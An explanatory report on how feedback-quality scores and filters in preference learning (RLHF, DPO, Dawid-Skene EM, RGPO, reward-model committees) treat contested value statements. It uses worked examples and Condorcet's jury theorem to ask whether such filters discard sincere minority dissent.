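# Testing feedback-quality scores on contested and adversarial value statements

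## Value statements, human feedback and the filters applied to it

Developers of AI chat systems train them partly on human opinion. They show people two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and adjust the system towards the kind of answer people pick. This is called preference learning. Its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), gained wide attention with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

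Most raters, the people who do the picking, are paid online workers. Some misread the question, some get tired, and a few click at random to finish sooner. Many developers therefore clean the feedback before they train on it. One way is to compute a feedback-quality score, a learned number that estimates how far to trust a rater or a single judgement. A rule called a filter then determines what happens to the feedback based on the score. Most such scores use agreement with other raters, or with a model trained on earlier judgements, as a sign of correctness.

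That rule is sensible for arithmetic, but much less obviously so for value statements, sentences that say what is good, right, harmful or acceptable, and which raters endorse, reject or grade. Ordinary feedback data contains plenty of them. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a rater in PRISM, a public dataset of graded chatbot conversations, who twice graded a chatbot's agreement with the claim that anyone who leads an insurrection can't be a good person. The rater gave the same response 63 out of 100 one time and 85 the other, and no reference work lists the correct grade.

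### How preference learning works

*The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) surveys 95 papers and describes the general method for training language models on human feedback. Developers start with a language model, often one they have already trained on examples of good answers. They have it write several responses to each prompt and pay crowdworkers to compare them. They use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which response people would prefer. Finally, they train the language model by trial and error to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

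Raters usually compare two responses at a time, though some studies have shown them four or nine. Kirk and colleagues found that most studies leave out the option "neither is good", so a rater with no view still has to pick something. Many interfaces record how strong a preference is, for instance on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that developers have often reduced these grades to a simple choice between A and B before fitting the reward model, so the data no longer distinguish weak preferences from strong ones.

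The reward model is typically a language model altered to output one number per response. The usual way to fit it is the Bradley-Terry formula. If response A has score a and response B has score b, then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

The chance that a rater picks A over B depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%.

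Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice. Each judgement therefore pushes on the gap between the two scores with a force equal to one minus that probability. A choice to which the model already gave 90% pushes with a force of 0.1, while a choice to which it gave 10% pushes with a force of 0.9. Judgements that run against the rest of the data therefore move the scores most. This is a good reason to remove random clicks, but the formula treats a considered objection in the same way as an accidental click.

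Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen response in each pair relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. Basic DPO gives every pair equal weight, as Lambert points out, so any sorting of good judgements from bad has to happen before training.

### Where the filter sits and what it can do

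Filters routinely discard some of the raters' feedback before fitting. Lambert describes a typical purchase of preference data, delivered in weekly batches over six weeks, in which the buyer expects to throw out a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones for poor quality.

A formula that Ghafouri and colleagues give for weighting feedback is a convenient way to see the options:

total loss = w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + w₃ℓ₃ + …

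Each ℓ is the loss on one judgement, and each w is the weight the filter assigns to that judgement. A weight of one keeps the judgement, a weight of zero removes it, and anything in between down-weights it. Relabelling leaves the weight unchanged but swaps the chosen and rejected responses, so training proceeds as if the rater had picked the other one.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used three of these four actions on a very large scale. They gathered 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million. Most of the 40 million had no original human label, and the team filtered these automatically. If a reward model from an earlier stage of the project gave the recorded winner a probability above 50%, the pair stayed as it was. Otherwise, a group of language models made a new judgement, guided by human-checked examples. A further check used a "gold" reward model trained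 only on human-verified judgements. A pair passed if its label matched the gold model and either the language-model judges or the earlier reward model.

Liu and colleagues then also trained on some of the discarded pairs, with winner and loser swapped. The average score of their strongest model over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. This is decent evidence that many of the rejected labels were the wrong way round, but weak evidence about value questions, since the average combines mathematics, factual accuracy, safety and general chat. They did tag pairs for controversiality in the smaller stage that involved human annotators, both to keep the sample varied and to choose the guideline that annotators followed.

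It matters whether the score attaches to a rater, a single judgement or an item (the prompt or statement being judged). Ghafouri and colleagues treat exclusion at each of these levels as a separate step. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* filter works on single judgements. Removing a rater discards more, because all of that person's answers are lost, including good answers to questions on which nobody disagrees. If the score was low because the rater belongs to a small rater group (people who share an outlook and so answer alike), the whole group may disappear from the data.

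Removing an item discards every annotator's view on that question. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, dropped 15% of its samples during quality control because annotators could not agree on the preferred output, and another 23% because their judging criteria were too vague or too specific. Dropping the disputed samples is understandable for a benchmark that needs one right answer per question, but it means the finished benchmark cannot show how a reward model behaves where annotators disagreed.

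### Contested and adversarial statements

Lambert contrasts the choice between two short poems about a goldfish with the question of who is president of the United States. The question about the president has a checkable answer, so a rater can be wrong whatever the other raters say. If nearly all of them are right, a score that penalises the one who disagrees works as intended. Most preference data is different. Lambert adds that the chosen response is often only the one a rater found better than the alternative on the screen, and not correct in any absolute sense.

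A contested statement is a value statement on which attentive raters give stable, opposed answers. One example is "Adult children have a duty to take in a parent who can no longer live alone." People can read this carefully and disagree, and they will give the same answers if asked again next month. This stability separates their answers from non-attitudes, which are answers from people who hold no view on the question. In the analysis by Ghafouri and colleagues, one PRISM rater graded the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a polite offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. That looks like a non-attitude, and a filter that drops it loses nothing. Someone who rejects the duty to parents every time, however, is giving sincere dissent, a considered minority judgement.

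A hypothetical case shows what the four actions do to a contested statement. Suppose 100 raters compare a response that affirms the duty with one that denies it, and 60 prefer the one that affirms it. If the filter keeps every judgement, the Bradley-Terry fit on this pair gives a score gap of 0.41, which corresponds to a 60% chance that a rater prefers the affirming response and so matches the raters' split. If the filter gives the 40 dissenting judgements half weight, that chance rises to 75%. If it removes them, no finite gap minimises the loss, and the gap keeps widening until training ends or other pairs in the data hold it back. Relabelling the 40 has the same effect, with 100 judgements behind it instead of 60, and either action trains the reward model as if the raters had all agreed.

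An adversarial statement is a value statement written so that a quality score is likely to misjudge the feedback on it. An example is "A fair landlord treats every applicant alike, and so refuses anyone who asks for a wheelchair ramp." The opening sounds like a plea for equal treatment, so a rater who skims will endorse the statement and miss that it recommends shutting disabled people out. If most raters skim, the majority answer is "endorse", and a score that uses the majority answer as its reference label (the answer it counts as correct) will rate a careful reader as unreliable for rejecting the statement.

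In this report, an adversarial statement is one aimed at the quality score, and its raters may all be honest. Adversarial examples, which several of the papers surveyed by Kirk and colleagues collect, are instead inputs meant to provoke a language model into a bad response.

Whether agreement is a useful guide depends on whether the raters agree and whether the majority answer is well founded, meaning that it has support apart from the number of people who give it. The statements in the table are invented.

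| | Majority answer well founded | Majority answer not well founded |
|---|---|---|
| Raters agree | "Kicking a dog for fun is wrong." Dissent is nearly always a slip, and an agreement-based score handles it well. | The landlord statement, if most raters skim. The score favours a shared mistake and penalises the careful few. |
| Raters divide | "Parents who give no antibiotics for a common cold are neglecting their child", if a modest majority rejects it. The score points the right way, but a filter that drops divided items loses a sound one. | The statement about ageing parents. The score counts the smaller camp as mistaken, with nothing but its size to go on. |

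An agreement-based score is suitable without reservation only in the top left cell. In the bottom left cell, the score gets the direction right, but it would have got it wrong if a few more raters had believed that antibiotics cure colds (antibiotics do not act on the viruses that cause colds). The score fails in both cells on the right. A developer can at least see from the agreement figures that raters divide over ageing parents, but those figures would not reveal any problem with the landlord statement.

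The ageing-parent statement may belong in a different cell, because some philosophers hold that there is a fact about what children owe their parents. If they are right, the majority is either right or wrong about the statement, and that determines which bottom cell it belongs in. The developer still has no agreed way to find out which cell that is, and counting raters does not provide one.

The standard pipeline mostly ignores these distinctions. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, it assumes that every rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling the answers recovers the true signal when raters disagree. Under that last assumption, a minority answer is an error almost by definition. Kirk and colleagues had already criticized simplifying assumptions about how stable, universal and objective human preferences are. Lambert still lists whether disagreement among raters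 is noise or signal as an open question.

When a developer filters a large body of feedback and reports that the reward model improved, the filter may have removed bad feedback or unpopular feedback. On statements like the one about the dog, the bad judgements are nearly always the unpopular ones, so a test that uses only such statements cannot distinguish a filter that removes careless feedback from one that removes dissent. To distinguish them, a test needs statements on which a careful rater may well end up in the minority.

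## How a feedback-quality score is learned

Preference data contain no list of correct answers, so a developer who wants to score feedback has to compare it with something else. Developers have used the answers of other raters, the outputs of other models, what a rater probably knows, the general pattern of the dataset, and the rater's own answer on another occasion. A rater who clicks at random scores badly by nearly all of these standards, but a sincere dissenter's score may depend on which one the developer uses.

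### Agreement with other raters

The simplest feedback-quality score is the share of items on which a rater agrees with the majority. Its weakness is that careless raters' votes count as much as careful raters' votes in determining the majority. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a model that estimates the correct answers and each rater's reliability together, giving more weight to reliable raters. Many current methods are based on it.

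In the model, every item has a true answer that nobody observes. Each rater has a confusion matrix, a table with one row for each possible true answer and one column for each answer the rater might give. One row might show that when response A is truly better, the rater picks A 80% of the time, calls a tie 15% and picks B 5%. The entries on the diagonal are the rater's chances of being right. The other entries record habits, such as calling a tie to avoid taking sides.

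At the start, both the true answers and the matrices are unknown. The fitting procedure, expectation-maximization (EM), alternates between them:

1. Take the current matrices as correct and compute, for each item, how probable each true answer is given the votes.
2. Take those probabilities as correct and recompute each rater's matrix from how often the rater gave each answer when each true answer was probable.
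3. Repeat until the figures stop changing.

The first step uses the formula

P(true answer is t, given the votes) ∝ π(t) × C₁(t, v₁) × C₂(t, v₂) × …

Here π(t) is the estimated share of items whose true answer is t, and C₁(t, v₁) is the entry in rater 1's matrix for answering v₁ when the true answer is t. The sign ∝ means the results still need dividing by their sum to make them add up to one.

An invented example shows how this procedure treats a lasting disagreement. Five raters answer 100 yes-or-no value statements. They all agree on 80 of them, and on the other 20 the same three raters always oppose the same two. Assume that each rater has a single accuracy for both answers, that everyone starts at 80%, and that yes and no are equally common. On the first pass, the majority answer to each contested statement has a probability of 80%. The second step then estimates accuracies of 96% for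 the three and 84% for the two, which raise the probability of the majority answer to 99.8%. After further rounds, the three approach 100% and the two approach 80%, the share of statements on which they agreed with the majority. The vote stayed three to two, but the majority answer became nearly certain because the procedure used the majority's answers to grade the raters and then used those grades to weigh the answers.

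Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, built this model into preference training. Their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), counts a vote for response A as +1, a vote for B as −1 and a tie as 0. (The published text attaches +1 to B in one passage and to A in another.) It runs EM on the votes and then gives each rater a reliability q, the mean of the three diagonal entries:

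q = (C(A, A) + C(tie, tie) + C(B, B)) / 3

Each item gets the label that EM found most probable. If that label is "tie", RGPO removes the item, because training needs a winner and a loser. For the items that remain, it measures how far the raters who took a side agree. It adds up the q of those who chose A and divides by the total q of everyone who took a side. Call the result P, and let

s = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

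This is one minus the entropy of the vote. It equals 1 when everyone who took a side took the same one and 0 when the weighted vote is even. The item's weight in training is then

weight = (tanh(s/λ) + 1) / 2

where λ is a setting that controls how steeply the weight rises with agreement. Huang and colleagues used λ = 1. A unanimous item then gets a weight of 0.88, an evenly divided one gets 0.50, and a three-to-two vote among equally reliable raters gets 0.51.

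The weight therefore never falls below one half, and a badly divided item keeps more than half the influence of a unanimous one. An appendix mentions normalising the output to the range 0 to 1. If this means stretching the weights to fill that range, the minimum of one half no longer holds, but the main formula contains no such step.

RGPO drops most divided items earlier, when it removes ties. Suppose that four raters compare responses A and B. If one response is truly better, each rater picks it 80% of the time and splits the remaining 20% evenly between the other response and a tie. If the responses are truly equal, each rater picks A 40% of the time, B 40% and a tie 20%. When the three true answers (A, tie and B) are equally common, a vote of two for A and two for B is twice as probable under a true tie as under the other two answers combined. The model has no fourth answer for sincere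 disagreement, so it treats an even split between committed camps as a pair of responses that nobody can tell apart.

Huang and colleagues found that switching from an unweighted vote to RGPO raised the share of items labelled as ties from 12.27% to 29.03% in one dataset and from 11.71% to 31.90% in the other. They interpret the increase as ambiguity that the unweighted vote had hidden. That may often be right, but the paper doesn't measure whether a tie reflects weak preferences or strong, opposed ones. RGPO also doesn't treat every even split as a tie. In one example, which asks for ways to keep food warm, it declared A the winner on a two-to-two vote.

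The tie category also lowers the reliability of raters who take sides. When EM labels a divided item a tie, it counts everyone who picked A or B as wrong. A rater who never calls a tie has a zero in the middle of the diagonal and cannot score above two thirds, however well the rest of their answers match the inferred labels. The formulas only partly support Huang and colleagues' argument that joint estimation protects raters who happen to get many ambiguous items. If EM assigns A and B equal probability on an item, a rater who picks A earns half a success and half a failure, however careful they were.

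In tests by Huang and colleagues, RGPO raised the trained models' win rates in 32 of 36 cases and lowered them in four. They trained two small language models, one from the Llama family and one from Qwen, on helpfulness judgements from two public datasets, MultiPref (10,461 comparisons by 227 raters) and part of HelpSteer2 (11,824 comparisons), using DPO and two variants of it, SimPO and IPO. The win rate was how often a model's responses beat those of an older GPT-4 model, measured on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. With DPO on MultiPref, for example, RGPO raised the Llama model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 43.7% to 46.6% but lowered the Qwen model's from 78.2% to 77.1%.

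Fifteen of the gains were statistically significant, ten of them with SimPO. Some of the SimPO gains partly reversed losses that SimPO itself had caused. On HelpSteer2, SimPO alone cut the Llama model's AlpacaEval win rate from 31.6% to 12.3%, and adding RGPO raised it only to 25.6%.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the new labels and the removal of ties. In Huang and colleagues' tests on Arena-Hard, the Llama model scored 43.7% with plain DPO and 46.6% with full RGPO. It scored 45.4% with the EM step but no weights, and 42.5% with the weights but no EM step. The items RGPO discards are therefore the first place to look when checking what it does to contested statements.

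A low q can also have causes unrelated to a rater's judgement. In MultiPref, most of the raters below 0.4 had labelled too few items for a stable estimate. HelpSteer2 does not identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues used each annotation's position in the record as a proxy for a person. A q estimated this way may describe a mixture of people, so a developer could not fairly use it to exclude anyone.

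Other descendants of Dawid and Skene's model work directly on the Bradley-Terry formula. Crowd-BT, from 2013, gives each rater a probability q of reporting the preference that the shared scores imply. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) writes the model as

P(the rater prefers A to B) = q × σ(a − b) + (1 − q) × σ(b − a)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the same curve as in the ordinary formula. When q is 0.1, the fit takes each of the rater's votes as evidence for the opposite answer. This is useful against a malicious rater who reverses every choice. Unfortunately, a rater group that sincerely takes the less popular side on most of the items it sees produces the same pattern.

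Many datasets have only one judgement per item, so there are no other votes to compare it with. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collective Preference Optimization*, let the language model in training take the place of the missing raters. They suppose that a collective preference exists for each pair and compute the probability w that a recorded choice matches it:

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

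Here p is the probability that the current model gives to the recorded choice, and η is the rater's reliability, which is the average w across all of that rater's judgements. Training then puts weight w on the recorded choice and 1 − w on the opposite one. Suppose a rater with a reliability of 70% makes a choice to which the model gives a probability of 10%. Then w is 0.21, so training puts most of the weight on the opposite choice. For a rater with a reliability of 90%, w would be 0.5, and the two choices would get equal weight.

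Cao and colleagues accept that people legitimately disagree on subjective topics, but say that such disagreements are "functionally equivalent to noise" for an algorithm seeking one unified preference. They are right, given that aim. They also prove that the procedure recovers each rater's true reliability, but the proof assumes that the model already matches the true collective preference. For contested statements, whether one such preference exists is itself in dispute.

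### Agreement with models

A reward model can score any pair of responses without more human raters. If it scores the rejected response higher than the chosen one, the developer can treat the human label as suspect. Liu and colleagues' large filter worked this way.

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. Three ways of flagging a suspect label rely on agreement with models:

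- **Reward gap.** Train eight reward models on the dataset itself. For each pair, average the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one, and flag the pairs with the smallest averages.
- **Committee vote.** Take six publicly available reward models and count how many prefer the rejected response. Flag the pair if more than half do, or, in a stricter version, only if all six do.
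- **Language-model judge.** Ask GPT-4o to grade both responses, and flag the pair if the rejected one gets the higher grade.

Each can remove the flagged pairs or flip their labels, which makes eight methods. The other five methods use heuristics about the prompts and responses, such as how many topic tags a prompt has.

Yeh and Li cleaned four datasets with each method and used DPO to train a Llama model on the results. The datasets were Anthropic-HH, which contains crowdworkers' choices between responses in conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness; UltraFeedback, which has labels from GPT-4; PKU-SafeRLHF, which covers harmful prompts and combines human and AI annotation; and HelpSteer2. A separate reward model then graded the trained models' responses. The table below shows the average grades for the model-based methods, which are comparable only within a column.

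| Flagging method and treatment | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| Committee majority, remove | 7.287 | 4.253 | 8.478 | 6.834 |
| Committee majority, flip | 7.010 | 4.028 | 3.179 | 5.458 |
| Whole committee, remove | 6.278 | 4.050 | 3.273 | 5.211 |
| Whole committee, flip | 6.842 | 4.020 | 3.201 | 5.371 |
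| Reward gap, remove | 6.333 | 3.889 | 6.482 | 6.534 |
| Reward gap, flip | 5.248 | 4.114 | 6.125 | 5.207 |
| Language-model judge, remove | 6.113 | 4.189 | 6.928 | 5.657 |
| Language-model judge, flip | 5.766 | 3.991 | 5.745 | 5.300 |

Removal by committee majority had a higher average grade than every other method, including the heuristic ones, on all four datasets. Flipping the same labels instead lowered the grade on PKU-SafeRLHF to about half that of the model trained on uncleaned data.

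To explain why removing pairs generally works better than flipping their labels, Yeh and Li examined 50 flagged and 50 retained pairs from HelpSteer2. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any product data. Flipping the label can't fix a bad prompt, and some of the flagged labels were already correct. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for every result in the table. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only the pairs that the whole committee rejected also gave a very low grade, 3.273, while removing all the pairs that a majority rejected, which include those same pairs, gave the best result of all. Yeh and Li don't explain the low grade, and it makes it harder to attribute the poor result to flipping alone.

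The majority rule's lead also depends on the measure. Yeh and Li had GPT-4o compare responses from the cleaned-data and original-data models on 200 prompts, and by that measure the majority rule came first only on HelpSteer2. With another training algorithm, CPO, it lowered the average grade on that dataset from 6.920 to 4.305. The main measure is also circular, because it uses one reward model to evaluate filtering done by others, and this problem matters for testing any filter. Yeh and Li acknowledge that, without known correct labels, they cannot say how many bad labels each method catches or how many good ones it wrongly flags. They also warn that automatic cleaning may remove minority viewpoints.

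An earlier study by Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, looked more closely at the labels that committees reject by comparing the human choices in Anthropic-HH with those of eight high-scoring reward models. No model agreed with the human choice for 7.11% of the pairs, and only one to three did for another 18.66%. Together, these two groups made up 39% of the harmlessness data but only 21% of the helpfulness data.

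Yeh and colleagues then had three new people judge 160 of the pairs and explain their answers, with "both are good" and "both are bad" among the options. They attributed 64% of the cases where every reward model and most of the new judges opposed the original label to mislabelling. They attributed only 2% of the cases where the new judges disagreed with each other to mislabelling, and almost all the rest to subjective requests (28%), different criteria (29%) and different thresholds for applying a criterion (37%). The samples are small, and the first group included only cases where most of the new judges had already opposed the label. Still, this is decent evidence that a label rejected by every reward model is often wrong, and that mislabelling rarely explains why people disagree.

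A model-based score for a sincere dissenter depends on whether the models' judgments match the dissenter's view, regardless of how many raters share it. A committee of models could therefore favor a view that 40% of raters hold and flag the other 60%. The models in a committee of six are also not necessarily independent. Yeh and colleagues note that such models typically learn from datasets like UltraFeedback, whose responses were rated by GPT-4, so a committee's score may partly measure agreement with GPT-4.

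### The rater's presumed knowledge

Raters who lack the knowledge to judge a response tend to reward what they can see, such as its length or its agreement with the user. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, proposed adjusting the Bradley-Terry model for how well a rater's feedback probably matches their true values or preferences. In a test where raters were likely to be unreliable, the adjusted method assigned more value to features like factual accuracy than existing methods did.

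A common way to represent a rater's ability, which *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) uses in its analysis, is to multiply the score gap by a number β:

P(the rater prefers A to B) = σ(β × (a − b))

At β = 0 the rater chooses at random, and as β grows the choice approaches perfect reliability. A β of 1 gives the ordinary formula. When two responses' scores differ by one point, a rater with a β of 0.2 has a 55% chance of picking the better response, and a rater with a β of 3 has a 95% chance. During training, a judgement from a rater with a low β changes the scores only slightly.

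A single reliability score per rater is crude, because a nurse may judge medical answers well and legal ones poorly. *The Expertise Problem* (2022) makes reliability depend on both the rater and the rater's specialisation in the relevant part of the task.

The workshop paper's standard allows an unusual amount of dissent because it compares a rater's feedback only with that rater's own values. Someone who understands both responses and rejects the duty to take in a parent is reliable by that standard, even if nobody agrees. However, β is difficult to estimate. Professional qualifications, or a short test with checkable questions, would give an independent measure. On the statement about antibiotics and colds, a developer could reasonably trust raters who know what antibiotics do, but it is much less clear what a rater would need to know to be an expert on what children owe their parents.

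Without an independent measure, the developer has to infer β from the comparisons. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* uses an EM procedure to learn item scores and worker competence together. Such a procedure rates workers as competent when their choices match the scores, which are estimated from everyone's choices. The competence estimate therefore measures agreement with other raters, and raters who are consistently in the minority will score low for the same reason as in the five-rater example.

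### Fit to the bulk of the data

A developer can also score the quality of feedback without repeated votes, outside reward models or any information about who gave it. The developer fits a model to the whole dataset in a way that resists outliers, then looks for judgements that fit the model badly. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) do this with a method called Hölder-DPO in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*.

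They assume that a dataset mixes clean judgements with flipped ones, in which someone has recorded the winner as the loser, and that fewer than half are flipped. They also assume that a model of the clean data would give the flipped judgements a probability close to zero. Under ordinary DPO these judgements would move the model most, since a choice to which the model gives probability p pushes with a force of 1 − p, as in reward-model training. In Hölder-DPO, the force becomes

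pᵞ × (1 − p)

for some positive setting γ. With γ = 2, a choice at 50% pushes with a force of 0.125, and a choice at 10% pushes with a force of 0.009, a hundred times less than under ordinary DPO. As a label becomes more extreme, its influence fades towards zero. Statisticians call this the redescending property, and Fujisawa and colleagues prove that DPO and four of its variants lack it.

After training, a judgement's score is the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice, which estimates how likely the judgement is to be clean. The method also estimates what share of the dataset is flipped, so the developer knows roughly how many of the lowest-scoring judgements to remove. Fujisawa and colleagues report that the method accurately detected mislabelled pairs in controlled datasets. It also found substantial noise in Anthropic-HH, where removing the suspect labels improved training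 with several methods.

Correctness here means fitting the pattern that most of the data follow. The method has to assume that fewer than half the labels are flipped, because a dataset with every label reversed is just as orderly as the original. The assumption about near-zero probabilities fails on a contested statement that divides people 60 to 40, because an accurate model would give the dissenting choice 40%. A dissenting judgement then gets a middling score and may stay in the data. If only 5% of people hold a view, their judgements look much like recording errors, and a filter is likely to remove them.

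*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that the preference label is flipped for each pair of responses. It uses the lengths of the two responses, how improbable their wording is under the language model, and the model's current preference between them. The estimate adjusts the pair's weight in training. The weight is zero at a flip probability of 50% and negative above that, and a negative weight makes training favour the response the rater rejected.

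To test this, Xu and colleagues flipped labels themselves, using a rule based on features of the same kind. With 40% of the labels flipped in UltraFeedback, a small model trained by their method picked the better response 70.8% of the time, compared with 51.9% for DPO. The predicted flip probabilities had a correlation of 0.935 with the real ones. This is good evidence that the method can undo errors caused by length and wording. But Xu and colleagues assume that one general model describes what people intend and that distraction or tampering then corrupts the record, which rules out sincere dissent from the start, so the test provides no evidence about it. A label comparing two long answers to a hard moral question might get a high flip probability just because the answers are long.

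### Consistency with oneself

The remaining option, which doesn't require anyone else's opinion, is to give a rater some of the same items twice and count how often the answers match. A rater who clicks at random between two responses will match about half the time, while careful raters can do much better. In *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for AI-generated video, one annotator repeated 750 comparisons and gave the same answer in 89.7% of them.

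The developer needs to repeat enough pairs, far enough apart that raters don't remember their first answers. With only ten repeated pairs, a rater who clicks at random will give the same answer twice on eight or more of them about 5% of the time. The two responses should also swap sides when a pair is repeated, because otherwise a rater who always clicks on the left would look perfectly consistent.

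Raters can also report their own confidence, which takes less work than repeating items. MultiPref includes these reports, and Huang and colleagues removed the 1,712 of 41,844 judgements that raters had marked as unsure or as guesses. The Llama model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 43.7% to 45.2%, about half the gain from RGPO, though its raw win rate on AlpacaEval fell slightly.

Self-consistency protects sincere dissent better than the other standards, because a person who rejects the duty to parents every time gets the top score regardless of what others think. But consistent mistakes also get the top score. Someone who skims the landlord statement from the previous section twice will probably endorse it both times. The score can detect non-attitudes and careless feedback, but it doesn't measure whether a consistent answer is good.

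The table compares the five standards. The verdicts in the last column are inferences from how the scores work, not measured results.

| Standard | What the developer needs | What stands in for correctness | Expected verdict on sincere dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other raters | Several judgements per item and the raters' identities, or a model in place of the missing votes | The answer that best explains all the votes | Unreliable if the camp is small; an even split may count as a tie, which lowers the reliability of both camps |
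| Models | One judgement per item and some reward models or a language-model judge | The response the models prefer | Reliable if the models share the view, suspect if they don't |
| The rater's knowledge | Qualifications or test results, or else many comparisons | The rater's own informed preference | Reliable if the measure of knowledge is independent; otherwise the same as for other raters |
| The bulk of the data | One judgement per item and a model fitted to the whole dataset | The choice that fits the general pattern | Suspect if the view is rare, uncertain if it is common |
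| The rater's other answers | Repeated items | The same rater's earlier answer | Reliable, as are stable mistakes |

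## When agreement between raters is evidence of correctness

The argument for trusting agreement goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which concerns a group voting between two options, one of them correct. Suppose that every voter has the same probability, above one half, of picking the correct option, and that knowing whether one voter is right doesn't help predict whether another is. Then a larger group's majority is more likely to be right than a smaller group's, and with enough voters the majority is almost certain to be right.

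Raters who are only modestly accurate can form a highly accurate majority if their errors are independent. If each rater is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time in a group of five, 75% in a group of 11, and 98% in a group of 101.

A majority that good also makes a good reference label. A rater whose true accuracy is 90% will match a 98%-accurate label on about 88% of statements, and a 60%-accurate rater will match it on about 60%. The agreement score is therefore very close to the rater's true accuracy, and nobody has to look up a correct answer to compute it. This is a strong argument for treating agreement as evidence of correctness on ordinary factual questions.

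By the same arithmetic, if each rater is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 raters will be right only 2% of the time. An agreement score then rewards the raters who share the majority's mistake.

### The theorem's conditions on contested statements

Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that there is a correct answer, that voters do better than chance at picking it, and that their errors are independent. All three assumptions are doubtful for contested statements.

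According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, whatever makes an answer correct has to be a fact that doesn't depend on who votes or how the votes are counted. There is such a fact about whether antibiotics cure colds, but people dispute whether there is one about the duty to take in an ageing parent. The fact doesn't have to be a moral truth that holds for everyone everywhere. If a society had already settled on a norm about ageing parents, that norm could serve as the correct answer. The raters' own vote could not, because if "correct" just means whatever most of these raters say, the majority is right by definition, and a theorem about how often majorities find the truth adds nothing.

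Often the question is ambiguous. In the encyclopedia's example of a presidential election, it may be unclear whether voters should pick whoever would best promote the public good or whoever would best satisfy the citizens' preferences. "Which response is better?" is at least as ambiguous. Different criteria and thresholds explained most of the disagreements in Yeh and colleagues' sample, and raters who are answering different questions can all be right.

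Competence depends on the kind of task. A rater can be right about nine value statements in ten and still be wrong about nearly every statement of one type, such as those built like the landlord statement. The problem is worse for contested statements. If one camp is right about the duty to parents, members of the other camp are wrong almost every time, far below chance. Competence is a premise of the theorem, so counting votes can't establish which camp has it.

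Independence is the condition that real groups break most often. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call it "notoriously violated". Keeping raters apart doesn't make them independent, because people who never speak to each other can still share evidence, a language, a set of concepts or a noisy room. Raters on the same project also share instructions, worked examples and a screen layout.

Suppose 80% of statements are plain, and each rater judges those correctly 70% of the time. The other 20% have some misleading feature, and each rater judges those correctly 30% of the time. Overall, each rater is right 62% of the time. If errors were independent across the whole set, a majority of 101 raters would be right 99% of the time. Instead, the majority is right about 80% of the time, because it gets nearly all the plain statements and almost none of the misleading ones. Adding more raters won't raise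 that figure. This agrees with Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem that large crowds do better than small groups but remain fallible.

It is also hard to satisfy the independence and competence conditions together. Making the errors independent requires holding fixed everything the raters share, including the wording of the statement. But with the wording of the landlord statement, the typical rater does worse than chance. Raters are competent on average over many statements, where their errors are correlated, but that competence is not safe to assume for a single statement, where their errors may be independent.

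One reasonable defence of agreement doesn't rely on Condorcet. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) quotes a version of it: if several people give similar answers to 40 questions, chance is a poor explanation, so they must be drawing on a common source of information. That seems right, and it is a good reason to distrust a rater whose answers resemble nobody else's. But the common source could be a religion, a profession or a political party. When raters divide into two stable camps, chance is an equally poor explanation for the agreement within each camp, yet the camps can't both be right where they disagree.

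### Ten raters in two groups

Suppose seven raters from group A and three from group B endorse or reject 100 value statements. Sixty of the statements are ordinary, like the one about kicking a dog, and each rater answers them correctly 95% of the time. The other 40 are contested. The two groups take opposite positions on them, and each rater follows their own group's position 95% of the time.

Group A's line is the majority answer, so a score based on agreement uses it as the reference label. A rater from group A scores 0.95. A rater from group B gets 57 of the 60 ordinary statements right and matches group A's line on two of the 40 contested ones, for a score of 0.59.

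The B raters are just as careful as the A raters, but they score 0.59, the same as someone who flips a coin on 80% of the statements and answers the rest like an A rater. From the score alone, a developer can't tell whether the three B raters are attentive people who disagree or are mostly clicking at random.

What happens next depends on how the developer turns scores into weights. One standard choice is the log-odds of the score q:

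weight = ln(q / (1 − q))

These weights are justified if raters err independently and both answers are equally likely before anyone votes, because adding them up then gives the log-odds that an answer is correct. An A rater's weight is 2.94 and a B rater's is 0.36. On a contested statement, the seven A raters have a total weight of 20.6 and the three B raters 1.1, so a 70/30 split becomes about 95/5. If the weight is proportional to the score instead, the split becomes about 79/21.

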